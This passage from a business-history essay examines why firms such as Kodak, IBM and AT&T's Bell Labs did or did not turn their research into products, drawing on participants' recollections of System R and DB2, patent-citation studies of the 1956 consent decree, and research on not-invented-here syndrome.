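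Fujifilm faced the same threat and survived. Like Kodak, it realised in the 1980s that photography would become digital, and it kept taking profits from film while investing in the new technology (*The Economist*, quoted in Kastelle, 2012, *Lessons From Kodak's S-Curve Problems*). But it also applied what it knew about making film to flat-panel screens, drugs and cosmetics, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These products needed expertise in chemistry and thin coatings that an electronics company couldn't simply buy as parts.

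Kodak had tried something similar. It bought the drug company Sterling for $5.1 billion in 1988, and by 1991 its health division produced about a quarter of its earnings. But it had borrowed the money for the purchase. George Fisher, who became chief executive in 1993, said that film was the only business generating enough cash and could not support all the others. Kodak sold Sterling's businesses in 1994 for about $6.2 billion and spun off its chemical company around the same time to concentrate on photography, including digital photography.

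Kodak gave up businesses like those that later helped Fujifilm, partly to pay for a move into digital photography, where it would earn far less than it had from film. That is hard to reconcile with the story that Kodak refused to go digital. Shih thinks that following Fujifilm's path would have meant abandoning one of the best consumer brands in the world, which few managers would have done in 1994.

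Kodak's shareholders could have done well even if the company didn't last forever. It could have wound down its film business slowly and paid out the profits, or found a buyer while film was still making money. Vinokurova and Kapoor report that Kodak's managers once sought bids for the whole company.

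## IBM's relational database and RISC processor

Relational databases threatened IBM less directly than filmless cameras threatened Kodak, because customers would still need an IBM mainframe to run them. IBM's researchers had a relational database working by late 1976, but Oracle, a start-up whose founders had read the researchers' papers, put one on sale before IBM did.

Much of the inside story comes from people who took part. *The 1995 SQL Reunion* (McJones, 1997) is the edited transcript of a one-day meeting of IBM's former database developers, who could revise their remarks. Some of them spoke again at the Computer History Museum's *RDBMS Workshop* (2007). They were recalling events decades later, and most had worked on relational databases rather than on IMS, the successful IBM product that relational databases might replace.

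### What a relational database changed

IMS stored records in a hierarchy. Suppose a manufacturer keeps a record for each supplier, with the parts the supplier sells beneath it. A program can quickly list one supplier's parts by following the links down from that supplier. But it may have to search every supplier's records to find who sells a particular bolt, unless someone has built another path for that search. Programmers had to know the paths, and a change in the layout could force them to rewrite their programs.

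In 1970 Ted Codd, a researcher at IBM's San Jose lab, published a proposal to keep data in tables. One table could list suppliers, another parts, and a third could show which supplier sells which part. A user describes the data she wants, such as the names of all suppliers of a particular bolt, and the software determines how to find it.

That last step is difficult. To match 1,000 suppliers with 100,000 orders, the simplest method compares every supplier with every order, which takes 100 million comparisons. If both tables are already sorted by supplier number, the software can move down them together and read about 101,000 rows. If the user wants only one supplier's orders, using an index to find them is even faster. Michael Blasgen and Kapali Eswaran of IBM compared up to 15 methods in 1974 and early 1975 and found that the best choice depended on the query. A relational database therefore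 needs an optimizer, a component that chooses a method for each query. With IMS, the programmer chose the method, and it was hard for an optimizer to choose better than a good programmer did.

IMS ran fast, but its databases and applications were slow to change. Don Haderle, who helped develop DB2, IBM's later relational product, recalled at the Computer History Museum workshop that customers made these changes on Saturdays, so they got one attempt a week. With DB2 they could add a table and try a new program immediately. This helped most with small jobs that would never have reached the top of the programmers' list, such as a company's staff suggestion scheme.

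### System R and its first customers

IBM's researchers built a first prototype between 1973 and 1975 and began a more serious one, System R, around the end of 1974. The project never had more than 20 people at a time. One group worked on the query language, SQL, and the other worked on storage, including recovering data after a crash and preventing users from interfering with each other's changes.

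Pratt & Whitney, which makes jet engines, installed System R in 1977 to track parts and supplies. The drug company Upjohn used it for the results of clinical experiments, and Boeing joined later. In the reunion's session on *System R*, Blasgen, who managed the database researchers for a time, said these joint studies were brilliant for "forcing IBM to move" but doubted the researchers had learned much from them. Don Chamberlin, who helped design SQL, thought customers' complaints had made the system much more robust. He counted 251 bug reports, though the researchers found most of the bugs themselves.

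IBM's researchers had much stronger reasons to care about products than those at Xerox PARC. Ralph Gomory, the director of IBM Research, believed that a lab costing $100 million a year could not survive on money from the profitable divisions unless it created products for them. He wanted the lab to be "famous and vital", and Blasgen said being vital counted far more. In the 1980s the San Jose lab told its staff to write all software in PL/S, because the product developers would not accept anything else.

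| Year | IBM | Oracle and Ingres |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Codd publishes his proposal | |
| 1977 | Pratt & Whitney installs System R | Oracle's founders start their company |
| 1979 | By now IBM has decided to make a product from System R | Oracle releases its first database |
| 1980 | | Developers of Ingres, a Berkeley research project, start a company |
| 1981 | SQL/DS, based on System R, reaches its first customers | |
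| 1983 | IBM announces DB2 for its largest systems | |
| 1985 | DB2 goes on general sale | |

Larry Ellison, one of Oracle's founders, phoned Chamberlin to ask for System R's error codes so that his product would match it exactly. IBM refused because the codes were confidential, although it had already published the language.

### Eagle, the universal database

When System R began running at customers' sites, IBM's product developers were busy with a project called Eagle. According to Haderle, much of their funding came from IBM's storage business, whose managers had noticed that customers with IMS bought more disks. Those managers left the details to the software developers as long as the result sold more storage.

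IMS had begun as a system for one aerospace customer and become far more popular than anyone had planned for. IBM intended Eagle to rebuild IMS's foundations, but the project then became more ambitious. Chris Date worked on a single language for the project that would handle hierarchical data, relational data and networks of linked records, all in the same storage.

By 1979 Eagle had produced nothing that ran, and the storage managers were getting nervous. John Nauman, who worked on it, told the reunion's session on *DB2* that he realised the project was doomed when people were spending meetings about the specification discussing stray lines at the tops and bottoms of its pages. IBM's managers eventually dropped the universal language and chose SQL.

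Burton Grad, whose job at IBM Research in 1976 and 1977 was to move inventions into products, had heard that the promise of a universal database blocked every relational product for a couple of years. This is plausible, because a plan to do everything makes a smaller project look like duplication, even one that already works. Grad also remembered that IBM's product divisions had once ignored IMS itself, so IBM had already had a success that came from outside them.

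### How far did IBM protect IMS?

DB2's developers gave several examples of IBM putting IMS first. Marilyn Bohl, DB2's product manager, said that the division's head, Jack Bertram, limited how many customers could have DB2 because he might need the same support staff for a new version of IMS. Sharon Codd, who presented to customers between 1981 and 1983, could describe DB2 only as a tool for analysing data alongside IMS. Haderle said the marketing staff feared that customers would stop upgrading IMS if they thought something better was coming.

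Roger Miller, who worked on DB2, told the reunion that it had not been ready to compete with IMS. He remembered that it initially needed roughly twice as many instructions to do the same work. Bruce Lindsay, a researcher on System R, found this a little self-serving, since other companies were making good money from slower products. He said IBM "protects its own products". Miller replied that there was a little of each. At the later workshop, Haderle said DB2 had first cost about six times as much to run as IMS, and that this had fallen to twice as much by 1988. He and Miller may have been measuring different things, but a bank would have had good reason to stay with IMS at either figure.

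The replacement effect probably explains only part of this caution. IMS cost customers $1,500 a month, so if 1,000 of them had switched, IBM would have lost $18 million a year in fees, less whatever they paid for DB2. Haderle called software revenue "chump change" compared with hardware revenue. A customer who switched would still have needed an IBM mainframe, and probably a larger one if DB2 used more computing power.

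IBM had more to lose if a new database failed at a bank. Blasgen recalled that one fault in IMS upset so many customers that IBM's chief executive, Frank Cary, wanted to hear about every occurrence. The head of the software lab put his best programmers on IMS maintenance. A manager under that pressure could reasonably refuse to share support staff with an untested product. Nobody who was running IMS at the time made that argument at either meeting. Bohl came closest, having managed IMS work before she moved to DB2.

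IBM also tried to spare customers the choice by making DB2 run programs written for IMS. But when a relational database matched suppliers with their orders, it normally left out suppliers with no orders, which IMS programs expected to see. Jim Strickland, who worked on the products, thought this discovery did much to persuade IBM to keep the two databases separate. The limit was temporary, since Oracle soon had an operation that kept these suppliers in the results.

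Miller remembered that DB2's developers got most IMS programs to work, but 3% or 4% of the requests those programs made would still fail, and nobody could tell in advance which ones. A company might switch and discover the problem only when it ran its year-end accounts. IBM showed the software to a couple of customers, who rejected it, and the developers gave up around 1984 or 1985.

### Getting in through a weaker product

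Bob Jolls, a manager at IBM's Santa Teresa software lab, had a more modest task than the Eagle developers. He had to replace DL/1, a database for smaller mainframes that ran IBM's DOS operating system (unrelated to Microsoft's). DL/1 had not sold very well and wasn't quite compatible with IMS. Blasgen had been trying to sell System R inside IBM for two years and hoped, at best, for another meeting. Jolls phoned him to say that he had chosen System R.

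DL/1 had few defenders, so replacing it did not require anyone to admit that a successful product was out of date. Jolls thought Eagle also helped by keeping senior managers too busy to interfere. An IBM employee who worked on System R recalls in *List of Archived Posts* that the transfer went "under the radar" while the company was preoccupied with Eagle.

Blasgen recalled that within weeks IBM moved the project to Endicott, New York, where programmers had nothing to do because another project had ended. They had no database plans of their own to defend. They took both the language and the storage parts of System R, translated the code that wasn't already in PL/S and changed little else. IBM delivered SQL/DS to its first customers about two years after deciding to make it.

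Sharon Codd, citing Ted Codd, gave a different account of that decision. Large customers had begun using NOMAD, a National CSS product somewhat like a relational database. It ran on IBM mainframes but not on the models with several processors, so when Bank of America and Chevron needed more capacity, they bought machines from Amdahl, a competitor. IBM's top management received a report whenever the company lost a large mainframe sale. Cary asked whether IBM had invented this relational technology, heard that it had, and gave his approval.

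Both stories could be true, since Jolls needed a design and IBM had to find money for it. Cary's question makes a better anecdote, but the workshop heard it second-hand. In her version, IBM acted because it lost a hardware sale, after years of research papers had failed to persuade it.

The project's small size had helped it win approval, but starting with a weak product also left little money for later versions. IBM set a low price for SQL/DS because it expected to sell a great many of the mid-sized mainframes that ran it. It sold far fewer, and since revenue from SQL/DS had to cover its development, the budget shrank.

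### Why DB2 took until 1985

Santa Teresa kept the job of building a relational database for MVS, the operating system that banks and other large customers used for their most important work. The developers combined System R's query software with Eagle's storage software, which Strickland said they did with "great difficulty".

They first had to settle how much of System R to keep. Frank King, who had run the research project, wanted IBM to take it as it was. Nauman and Haderle wanted to restructure it for MVS. Jolls told them to use the researchers' code, and they did, but they later replaced parts of it. For example, System R turned each query into machine code, and the researchers were proud of how fast the code ran. Haderle's group found that this approach was hard to support at customers' sites and addressed the wrong performance problem, so they switched to a simpler method.

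Josephine Cheng, one of the programmers, kept System R papers all over her desk to help her understand the code. One routine had only 16 places for kinds of number. Each kind took up four places once IBM had allowed for missing values and Japanese characters, so four kinds filled the routine, and customers then asked for more kinds. Cheng still doubted that the first version of DB2 would have come out without the researchers' code, and said they had always answered her questions.

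Nauman left IBM in mid-1981 thinking that DB2 was about six months from shipping. It went to six customers in November 1982, and IBM announced it on 7 June 1983, but general sales did not start until April 1985. The early customers wanted features that the developers had thought unnecessary, including "Cold Start", a way of restarting the database. Adding Cold Start afterwards took 10 to 15 person-years.

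Politics explains only part of the delay. System R was running in late 1976, but IBM spent two or three years undecided before committing to a product in 1978 or 1979. DB2 then took about six more years to engineer. Oracle released its first database after only two years, but Ken Jacobs, who worked there, admitted that it "wasn't very reliable" and didn't run very fast. A department analysing its own data could tolerate those faults more easily than a bank processing payments.

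### Query by Example had customers but no division

Moshe Zloof, at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, developed Query by Example, which secretaries and executives could use to work with relational data without learning a language such as SQL. It showed an empty table on the screen. To find the suppliers of a bolt, a user typed "bolt" in the parts column and marked the suppliers column to be printed.

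It was also a complete database that could define tables, control access and check data. IBM offered it as an Installed User Program, a category that let Research sell directly to customers. Zloof counted 120 to 130 customers, including Bank of America, and about 80 uses within the Research Division alone.

No product division took over the whole of Zloof's system. His small group had relied on slow "brute force" methods to answer queries. Programmers also couldn't put a query inside an ordinary program, as they could with SQL, so companies couldn't use the system for much of their routine work.

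Around 1977 or 1978, IBM's research managers had two outsiders, Dick Case and Ashok Chandra, review System R and Query by Example. Chamberlin recalled that they recommended using Query by Example as another way to enter queries into System R. This would have combined Zloof's screen with System R's stronger optimizer and storage system, but IBM didn't do it at the time. Zloof later regretted that the groups had not worked together, and blamed egos and the distance between New York and California. IBM eventually offered something similar for DB2, but only for entering queries.

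Zloof gave the workshop conflicting accounts of who had supported the product. He first said that the Santa Teresa lab had, and later that only his own group had. In the second account, the group moved on to a new project and IBM discontinued the product. Selling directly from the lab had got Query by Example to customers quickly, but left no one to maintain it once the researchers lost interest.

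Zloof left to start his own company and spent a year to a year and a half rewriting the software, because IBM owned the original. He sold the company to Ashton-Tate, a maker of database software for personal computers, for about $4 million. He considered Microsoft's database program Access "purely QBE".

### The 801 and simpler processors

IBM's researchers had an even harder time getting a new kind of processor into the company's products. On many computers of the 1970s, a single instruction in a program could do several things, such as fetching a number from memory, adding it to another and storing the result. A reduced instruction set computer, or RISC, uses a separate instruction for each of those steps. Its programs need more instructions, but each is simple and finishes quickly, and the processor can start one before it has finished the last. If a complicated instruction takes ten ticks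 of the processor's clock, and four simple ones that do the same work average one tick each, the RISC machine finishes in four ticks instead of ten.

John Cocke's 801 project at IBM Research developed this approach. Blasgen, who managed both the 801 project and the database researchers, found the processor "much harder" to get out of the lab than the database, and he blamed secrecy. The System R researchers had published almost everything, and he was convinced that IBM would otherwise have ignored them. He remembered the 801 researchers publishing nothing, but George Radin described the machine in a 1982 paper, *The 801 Minicomputer*. Blasgen said IBM recognized the opportunity only after Sun Microsystems, which made powerful desktop computers, had adopted RISC. He called Sun's SPARC the first highly popular RISC design.

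Publishing gave Oracle most of what it needed to copy SQL, and Blasgen accepted that IBM would have done better not to publish if it had been certain to build SQL/DS and DB2 anyway. Another weakness in his comparison is that Pratt & Whitney and Boeing could try System R on computers they already owned, while it was still a research project. Customers could not try a new processor until somebody had built a computer around it, and they would then have needed new versions of their programs. The 801 might have been slow to reach products even if its designers had published every detail.

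Lindsay counted RISC among the technologies that IBM held back to protect weaker products, but he gave no details. The evidence for his claim is much thinner than the evidence about IMS.

Speakers at the workshop thought IBM's first RISC computer, the RT PC, came out in "1986 or so". IBM had no database for it, so customers had to use Oracle's. A later RISC machine, the RS/6000, had a similar gap. Haderle blamed Jim Cannavino, the executive in charge, who paid an outside company for database software instead of funding IBM's developers. Grad pointed out that IBM would sell just as much hardware if Oracle ran well on the machine. That reasoning made sense for a hardware manager, but it also meant IBM was helping its main database competitor.

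### What did the delay cost?

DB2 became what Haderle called a "multi-billion success" on mainframes, and the delay seems to have done little damage there. Lindsay thought the delay "criminal", but he said DB2 had no good relational competitor on MVS when it came out. Its main rivals were older databases with an added relational interface.

Nauman, Jim Gray and Franco Putzolu, who had all worked on Eagle, left IBM for Tandem, a computer company that was building its own relational database. Nauman said he wanted to work somewhere that didn't take four years to finish a product. Jerry Baker, who had helped adapt System R's code for DB2, later joined Oracle.

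IBM lost more on smaller computers. Around 1980 Blasgen saw Oracle's database at a trade show, running on a DEC machine about the size of a carton of cigarettes, whereas IBM had developed System R on a mainframe that filled a room. By about 2007 relational databases were an $18.6 billion-a-year market, according to research firm IDC's figures in InformationWeek's *IBM DB2's 25th Anniversary*, and IBM had to share it with companies that had started on small machines.

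But releasing DB2 sooner would not have put it on a DEC computer. Haderle said IBM did not discuss supporting other companies' machines in the 1970s and 1980s, because hardware managers ran the company. IBM was also slow to offer DB2 on its own small machines. Its personal computer group asked for a version and offered to pay for eight people to build it, but Haderle's group replied that eight were not enough. These decisions fit Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's business-model explanation better than the explanation that IBM was protecting IMS.

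If IBM had decided to make a product two years sooner, in early 1977, and the engineering had taken just as long, SQL/DS would have reached customers in 1979, the year of Oracle's first release. DB2 would have gone on general sale in 1983. IBM would probably have sold more databases to its mainframe customers and lost fewer developers. An earlier release might also have helped Oracle, because SQL, the IBM language Oracle was already using, would have become the standard sooner. Jerry Held, who worked on Ingres and at Tandem, thought copying IBM's language was one of Ellison's cleverest decisions, while Ingres and DEC lost ground with languages of their own.

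## Bell Labs and the 1956 consent decree

IBM's managers could have put a relational database on sale sooner, but after January 1956 AT&T's managers could not legally sell most of what Bell Labs invented outside telephony. That month, AT&T accepted a consent decree, a court-approved settlement that binds a company without a trial verdict, which barred it from every business except telecommunications. Under the decree's compulsory licensing terms, AT&T also had to let others use its patents, and it could charge nothing for those it already held.

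Bell Labs researchers are credited with inventing the transistor, the solar cell and the laser. The 1956 consent decree partly explains why AT&T let other companies build industries on all three, a record that may look even more careless than Xerox's. Under the decree, AT&T could not legally have gone into business selling solar panels to homeowners. But it had been free to enter other industries before 1956, and it had helped to negotiate the decree.

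### From the laboratory to the telephone

AT&T and its subsidiaries, together called the Bell System, did everything from basic physics to running the telephone network. Bell Labs invented equipment, Western Electric manufactured it, and the operating companies bought it. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the operating companies owned or controlled 98% of US long-distance telephone facilities and 85% of local ones. They bought all their equipment from Western Electric, which therefore made more than 90% of American telecommunications equipment.

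A Bell Labs researcher with a better telephone switch had a much easier path to production than the physicist at the pump company. Western Electric could count on selling the switch because its customers belonged to the same parent company. Bell Labs also had branch laboratories inside Western Electric's plants. Regulators let AT&T set telephone prices that covered its costs and earned a permitted return on its investment. Telephone subscribers therefore paid for much of the research, and AT&T had little reason to cut it.

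But the operating companies needed only telephone equipment, and Bell Labs worked on much more than that. When AT&T founded the lab in 1925, nobody knew which sciences would help with electrical communication. Harold Arnold, its first head of research, included metallurgy, optics, physiology and meteorology in his department's field. During the Second World War the lab also worked on radar, tank radios and machines for scrambling secret messages.

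By 1956, 58% of the Bell System's patents were most likely to be used outside the telephone and telegraph industry, or 69% under another classification. Many of these inventions had no obvious team anywhere in the company to take them on, even before the law kept AT&T from creating one.

### How many patents does a company normally leave unused?

In 1934 a Federal Communications Commission investigation reported that the Bell System owned or controlled 9,255 patents but actively used only 4,225 of them, or 46%. The decree came 22 years later, so it can't be the reason the rest were idle.

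An idle patent isn't necessarily a failed transfer. If an engineer finds three ways to connect a call and patents all of them, Western Electric will probably build only the best one. Two-thirds of the patents will be idle, even though the company got what it wanted from the research. A company may also hold patents to keep competitors from using them. The government later accused AT&T of this, alleging for example that the company had refused to let the telegraph industry use its basic vacuum tube patents.

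The count also gives a minor improvement to a plug the same weight as a major invention. It includes patents that AT&T controlled but may not have invented, and some that were probably too new to have been used yet. For these reasons, and because it comes from one company in one year, 54% is not a normal failure rate for research. But it does show that about half of a company's patents could go unused even when the company had a very productive lab, a manufacturer and a guaranteed customer in the same group. A similar share at another company is therefore not evidence of a problem by itself.

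### The lawsuit and AT&T's bargain

In January 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, accusing them of monopolising telephone equipment by using exclusive contracts and refusing to license patents. It wanted to split Western Electric into three competing companies, make AT&T buy its equipment through competitive bidding, and require AT&T to license its patents for reasonable royalties.

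The Department of Defense relied on Bell Labs for military research, and with its support AT&T got the case suspended in early 1952 because of the Korean War. After Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, his attorney general, Herbert Brownell, asked AT&T to suggest concessions it could make "with no real injury". AT&T offered in mid-1954 to license its patents, and the Justice Department eventually agreed to a settlement along those lines, which let AT&T keep Western Electric. A House committee later called the decree "devoid of merit".

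The decree made 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents, free to use. Before the decree, AT&T had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of a product's net selling price. It could still charge reasonable royalties on patents issued after the decree, but it had to license them to anyone who asked. The free licences did not extend to General Electric, RCA or Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with AT&T.

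Investors seem to have liked the bargain. In early 1954, as the settlement talks began, AT&T's shares rose to about 11% above the level predicted from the performance of other large companies. They did not fall back when the decree came. Investors presumably cared much more about AT&T keeping Western Electric than about patent royalties or any computers it might have sold.

AT&T did care somewhat about the royalties. From 1955, its pending patents were granted later than similar ones from other companies, which suggests it was trying to delay them past the cut-off date for free licences.

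The consent decree kept AT&T out of other industries, but AT&T's managers had accepted that restriction in return for keeping their telephone business intact. They may have underestimated what the computer industry would be worth, and so given up more than they realized in the settlement, but that would not mean they had failed to notice what their lab was inventing.

### Measuring what outsiders did with the patents

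Watzinger and colleagues tested whether the free licences led other companies to invent more. They counted citations, because an inventor who builds on an earlier patent has to cite it even if it is free to use. They used Bell patents issued before 1949, so that the lawsuit could not have affected what AT&T chose to patent. They compared each one with other owners' patents issued in the same year, in the same technical class and with the same number of citations before the lawsuit. The comparison covered 4,533 Bell patents and 70,180 others.

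Patents get fewer citations as they age, so just comparing the Bell patents before and after the settlement would be misleading. The figures below, calculated from the study's results, are citations by other companies per 100 patents per year.

| | 1949–1954 | 1955–1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison patents | 18.3 | 11.9 |
| Bell patents | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| Bell patents, if they had declined as much as the comparison patents | 17.9 | 11.5 |

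The Bell patents received 13.5 citations a year per 100 patents instead of the expected 11.5, an increase of 17%. That is only one extra citation a year for every 50 patents, or about 940 over six years if all 7,820 patents benefited equally.

About 70% of the increase came from individual inventors and young, small companies, whose citations rose by 32%. Citations from everyone else, mostly large or old companies, rose by about 6%, too little to distinguish from no change. Before the decree, AT&T had preferred to exchange licences with companies that had useful patents, and start-ups usually had few to offer.

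General Electric, RCA, Westinghouse and International Telephone and Telegraph gained nothing from the decree because of their existing agreements. Together they made 12% of all citations to Bell patents, and their citations did not rise. If Bell's fields of research had simply become more popular in the mid-1950s, these companies would probably have cited Bell patents more often too.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) published a revised version under the same title, in which they also found a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) reproduces the revised version's main chart, in which the Bell patents pull ahead in 1956, a year later than in the working paper. The lead disappears around 1960, roughly when the patents expired.

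Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, repeated the published analysis without transistor patents and again found that citations increased by about 17%. But *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, which appears to be an earlier version of the research, reports an increase of 7%. The evidence that citations rose is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they rose.

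Citations also miss companies that used a free Bell patent to make an ordinary product and patented nothing themselves, as well as inventors who kept their improvements secret. Patent examiners add some citations, so the inventor may never have seen the earlier patent. The 2017 paper estimates that the additional patents were worth up to $5.7 billion, or $5.8 billion in the published version. The 2017 figure is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made the new inventions without Bell's patents.

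The working paper also reports a 25% increase in the total number of patents in fields where Bell's patents had become free. This increase is harder to attribute to the decree because it began in 1953, three years before the decree.

### Free patents without customers

The lawsuit was about telephone equipment, but free patents made no measurable difference there. Almost all the additional citations came from patents outside telecommunications, many of them in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles.

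A telephone manufacturer could now copy Bell's designs for free, but it still had almost no customers, because the operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. One witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was "rather a useless thing" without a market. Stanley Barnes, who took part in the settlement, had predicted in 1954 that licensing would be "only good window dressing".

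This result matters because the patents had become free in every industry at once. The industries differed in who controlled what Teece calls the complementary assets, here mainly the sales channels. AT&T owned the telephone network but had no similar control over the makers of audio equipment. Access to an invention was enough for outsiders only where they could also reach customers.

AT&T's own telecommunications patenting did not slow down, which suggests that the field had not run out of things to invent. The Bell System was broken up in 1984, after a second antitrust suit. Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022), in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, found that US inventors' telecommunications patents then increased by 19%. The growth came from companies unrelated to Bell. Bell's successor companies patented less, though they produced as many top inventions as before.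 The technology had changed a great deal since 1956, so the two events aren't directly comparable, but these results are what one would expect if Bell's control of the customers had been the main obstacle.

Xerox's antitrust settlement had a different result. Robin Mamrak found that compulsory licensing of Xerox's patents led Japanese competitors to innovate more within the copier industry, including by making smaller desktop machines. Xerox had a strong sales force, but it did not own the businesses that bought copiers.

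### The transistor reaches other companies

John Bardeen, Walter Brattain and William Shockley invented the transistor at Bell Labs in 1947. Like a vacuum tube, a transistor switches or amplifies an electric current, but it was smaller, more reliable and more efficient, so engineers could build products that would have been impractical with tubes.

AT&T began licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952, four years before the decree. That April, more than 100 people from about 40 companies attended a nine-day course on how to make transistors, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. More than 30 companies then took licences. Each paid $25,000 in advance, which AT&T credited against future royalties. The royalty rate from 1953 was 2%, so the advance covered the first $1.25 million of sales. AT&T charged no royalties on transistors for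 hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

The antitrust case was one reason for this generosity, because high prices would have drawn attention to AT&T's power. Some Bell engineers also wanted other companies to work on the transistor. Jack Morton, for example, expected Bell Labs to learn from their improvements.

Jack Kilby attended the course for a small electronics company, Centralab, and later became a co-inventor of the integrated circuit. Masaru Ibuka obtained a licence for Sony, then a young company struggling to stay in business. Sony's pocket radio later sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal from Bell Labs to help it mass-produce transistors.

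Nagler and colleagues found that citations to 72 of Bell's transistor patents rose by about 135% relative to similar patents after licensing began. The 2017 working paper put the increase at 52%, using a broader definition of a transistor patent and different comparison patents. Because it's hard to find a fair comparison for something as important as the transistor, Nagler and colleagues also compared citations from different industries to the same patents, and again found a large increase outside telecommunications.

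When the decree cut the royalties to zero in 1956, citations did not rise further. A standard licence that anyone could buy seems to have mattered more than removing the last 2% of the price.

Companies that attended Bell's courses increased their citations by about 600% relative to the comparison group's average, while other companies increased theirs by about 100%. This suggests that the practical instruction helped, though the companies that attended were probably already the most eager to use transistors. So few companies attended that the others still accounted for two-thirds of the total increase. Bell had published the course contents in books that engineers called "Ma Bell's cookbook", so a company could learn a lot without attending.

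People leaving Bell Labs may also have spread the technology. Shockley left in 1956 to start his own semiconductor company in California, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought such departures and Bell's liberal licensing had started the growth of Silicon Valley. But the increase in citations to the transistor patents came from inventors with no known connection to Bell. Inventors who had worked for the company, or had collaborated with people who had, did not cite the patents more. Former employees could still have mattered a great deal to particular companies, as Teal did to Texas Instruments.

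The transistor is a poor example of failed internal transfer. The Bell System was making transistors in a factory within five years of the invention, and it had never sold pocket radios.

### Unix and the limits of a patent licence

Bell Labs researchers created Unix, a computer operating system, in 1969. The decree affected its spread mainly by barring AT&T from other businesses, which kept the company from selling Unix as an ordinary computer company would have. AT&T instead licensed the code cheaply to universities, and programmers at Berkeley extended it and distributed their own version. The decree's free patent licences had little to do with the spread of Unix, because outside users needed a copy of the code more than permission to use a patent.

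The citation studies cover only patents issued years before Unix existed, so they may understate how much outsiders gained from AT&T's absence from the computer business.

### What AT&T lost and what others gained

When a company stops paying AT&T a royalty, it gains what AT&T loses. The public as a whole benefits when free access leads someone to use an invention they would not otherwise have used.

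Suppose five companies could each earn $200,000 from a Bell patent, before paying for the licence. AT&T charges $100,000 for a licence. Three companies pay, but the other two are start-ups that can't reach an agreement with AT&T's lawyers. If the patent becomes free, AT&T loses $300,000 and the three licensees together save the same amount. The two start-ups gain $400,000 between them, which is the net benefit to society.

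Peter Grindley and David Teece suggested that AT&T's licensing policy may have created far more wealth than the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped rebuild Western Europe after the war. Nobody has calculated whether it did, and the number of additional citations is too small to support the claim. But a few inventions such as the transistor could account for most of the gain, and citation counts are a poor measure of their value.

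The benefit would shrink if companies that lost their patents stopped doing research. After the settlement, AT&T built somewhat less on its own earlier patents, but other companies built on them more, which more than made up for the decline. AT&T's total number of patents kept growing, though slightly more slowly than Watzinger and colleagues would have expected from other companies' patenting in the same fields. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 employees in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960, and AT&T moved more of its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

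Watzinger and colleagues acknowledge that few other companies would have reacted so mildly. AT&T had a monopoly, and its regulators allowed it to recover its research costs from telephone subscribers. Kodak, which earned large patent fees while its film sales were collapsing, would have had far more to lose from a similar decree.

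## Whether established teams reject outside ideas

A 1956 court order kept AT&T from selling most of what Bell Labs invented outside telephony. Most companies face no such order, but an invention can still go unused because the engineers who would have to adopt it don't want it. Researchers whose inventions are rejected this way often blame not-invented-here syndrome, a stable team's tendency to reject outside ideas.

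Hannen, Antons and colleagues, in *Containing the Not-Invented-Here Syndrome in external knowledge absorption and open innovation* (2019), define not-invented-here syndrome as a person's negative attitude towards knowledge from another field, another organisation or unit, or another place. The definition comes from Antons and Piller's research review, *Opening the black box of "not invented here"* (2015). Someone with this attitude rejects an idea because of where it came from, regardless of its merit.

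A team can also fail to use an idea because its members rarely talk to outsiders and never heard of it. Or they may have considered it carefully and found it too expensive, too risky or incompatible with their existing products. IBM's managers had reasons of this kind for keeping banks on IMS, whatever they felt about the researchers' database. More contact with outsiders would help a team learn about new ideas, but it wouldn't resolve an incompatibility.

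It is often hard to tell which of these has happened. VDMA, a German engineering association, posted six technical problems that its member companies had not solved, and received nearly 20 proposals for each. Hannen and colleagues report that many of the proposals were feasible, but the members adopted none of them and insisted on developing their own solutions. Each problem needed only one solution, so most of the proposals would have been rejected anyway, but it is suspicious that none was chosen for any of the six problems. We don't know what it would have cost to adapt the best proposals, so the engineers may have had good reasons to reject them.

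In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Beating 'Not Invented Here' Syndrome*, a former head of the German subsidiary of SC Johnson, a consumer goods company, recalls that the parent company paid little attention to an air freshener that an Asian subsidiary had launched successfully. The German subsidiary came across it by chance, launched it with minor changes and took half the local market. The former manager partly blames a bias towards American innovations. But poor communication may explain much of the neglect, since the German subsidiary found the product only by chance.

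### Fifty project teams in one laboratory

Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, studied the research and development site of a large American corporation. The site employed about 735 people, including 345 engineers and scientists who each belonged to only one project team. Katz and Allen got complete data on 50 teams.

On one randomly chosen day a week for 15 weeks, the researchers asked the engineers and scientists to list everyone they had talked to about work that day, inside or outside the lab. The response rate was 93%. Both participants reported 68% of the conversations within the lab, so the records seem fairly reliable.

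Seven department managers and two laboratory directors rated the projects they knew well on a scale from 1 to 7, considering schedules, budgets, innovativeness and cooperation with the rest of the company, among other things. An average of 4.7 of them rated each project, and they largely agreed with one another.

| Average time members had spent on the team | Number of teams | Mean rating | Standard deviation |
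|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 10 | 4.29 | 0.99 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 10 | 4.89 | 0.67 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 10 | 4.87 | 0.70 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 10 | 4.82 | 0.59 |
| 5 years or more | 10 | 4.07 | 0.52 |

The longest-standing teams scored about 0.8 points below the teams in the three middle groups. The gap is substantial, but teams with similar tenure also differed a good deal from each other. A calculation from the figures in the table suggests that the five tenure groups account for about a fifth of the variation in ratings.

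### What the performance curve shows

Katz and Allen also fitted a curve to the ratings:

Y = a·X^b·e^(−cX)

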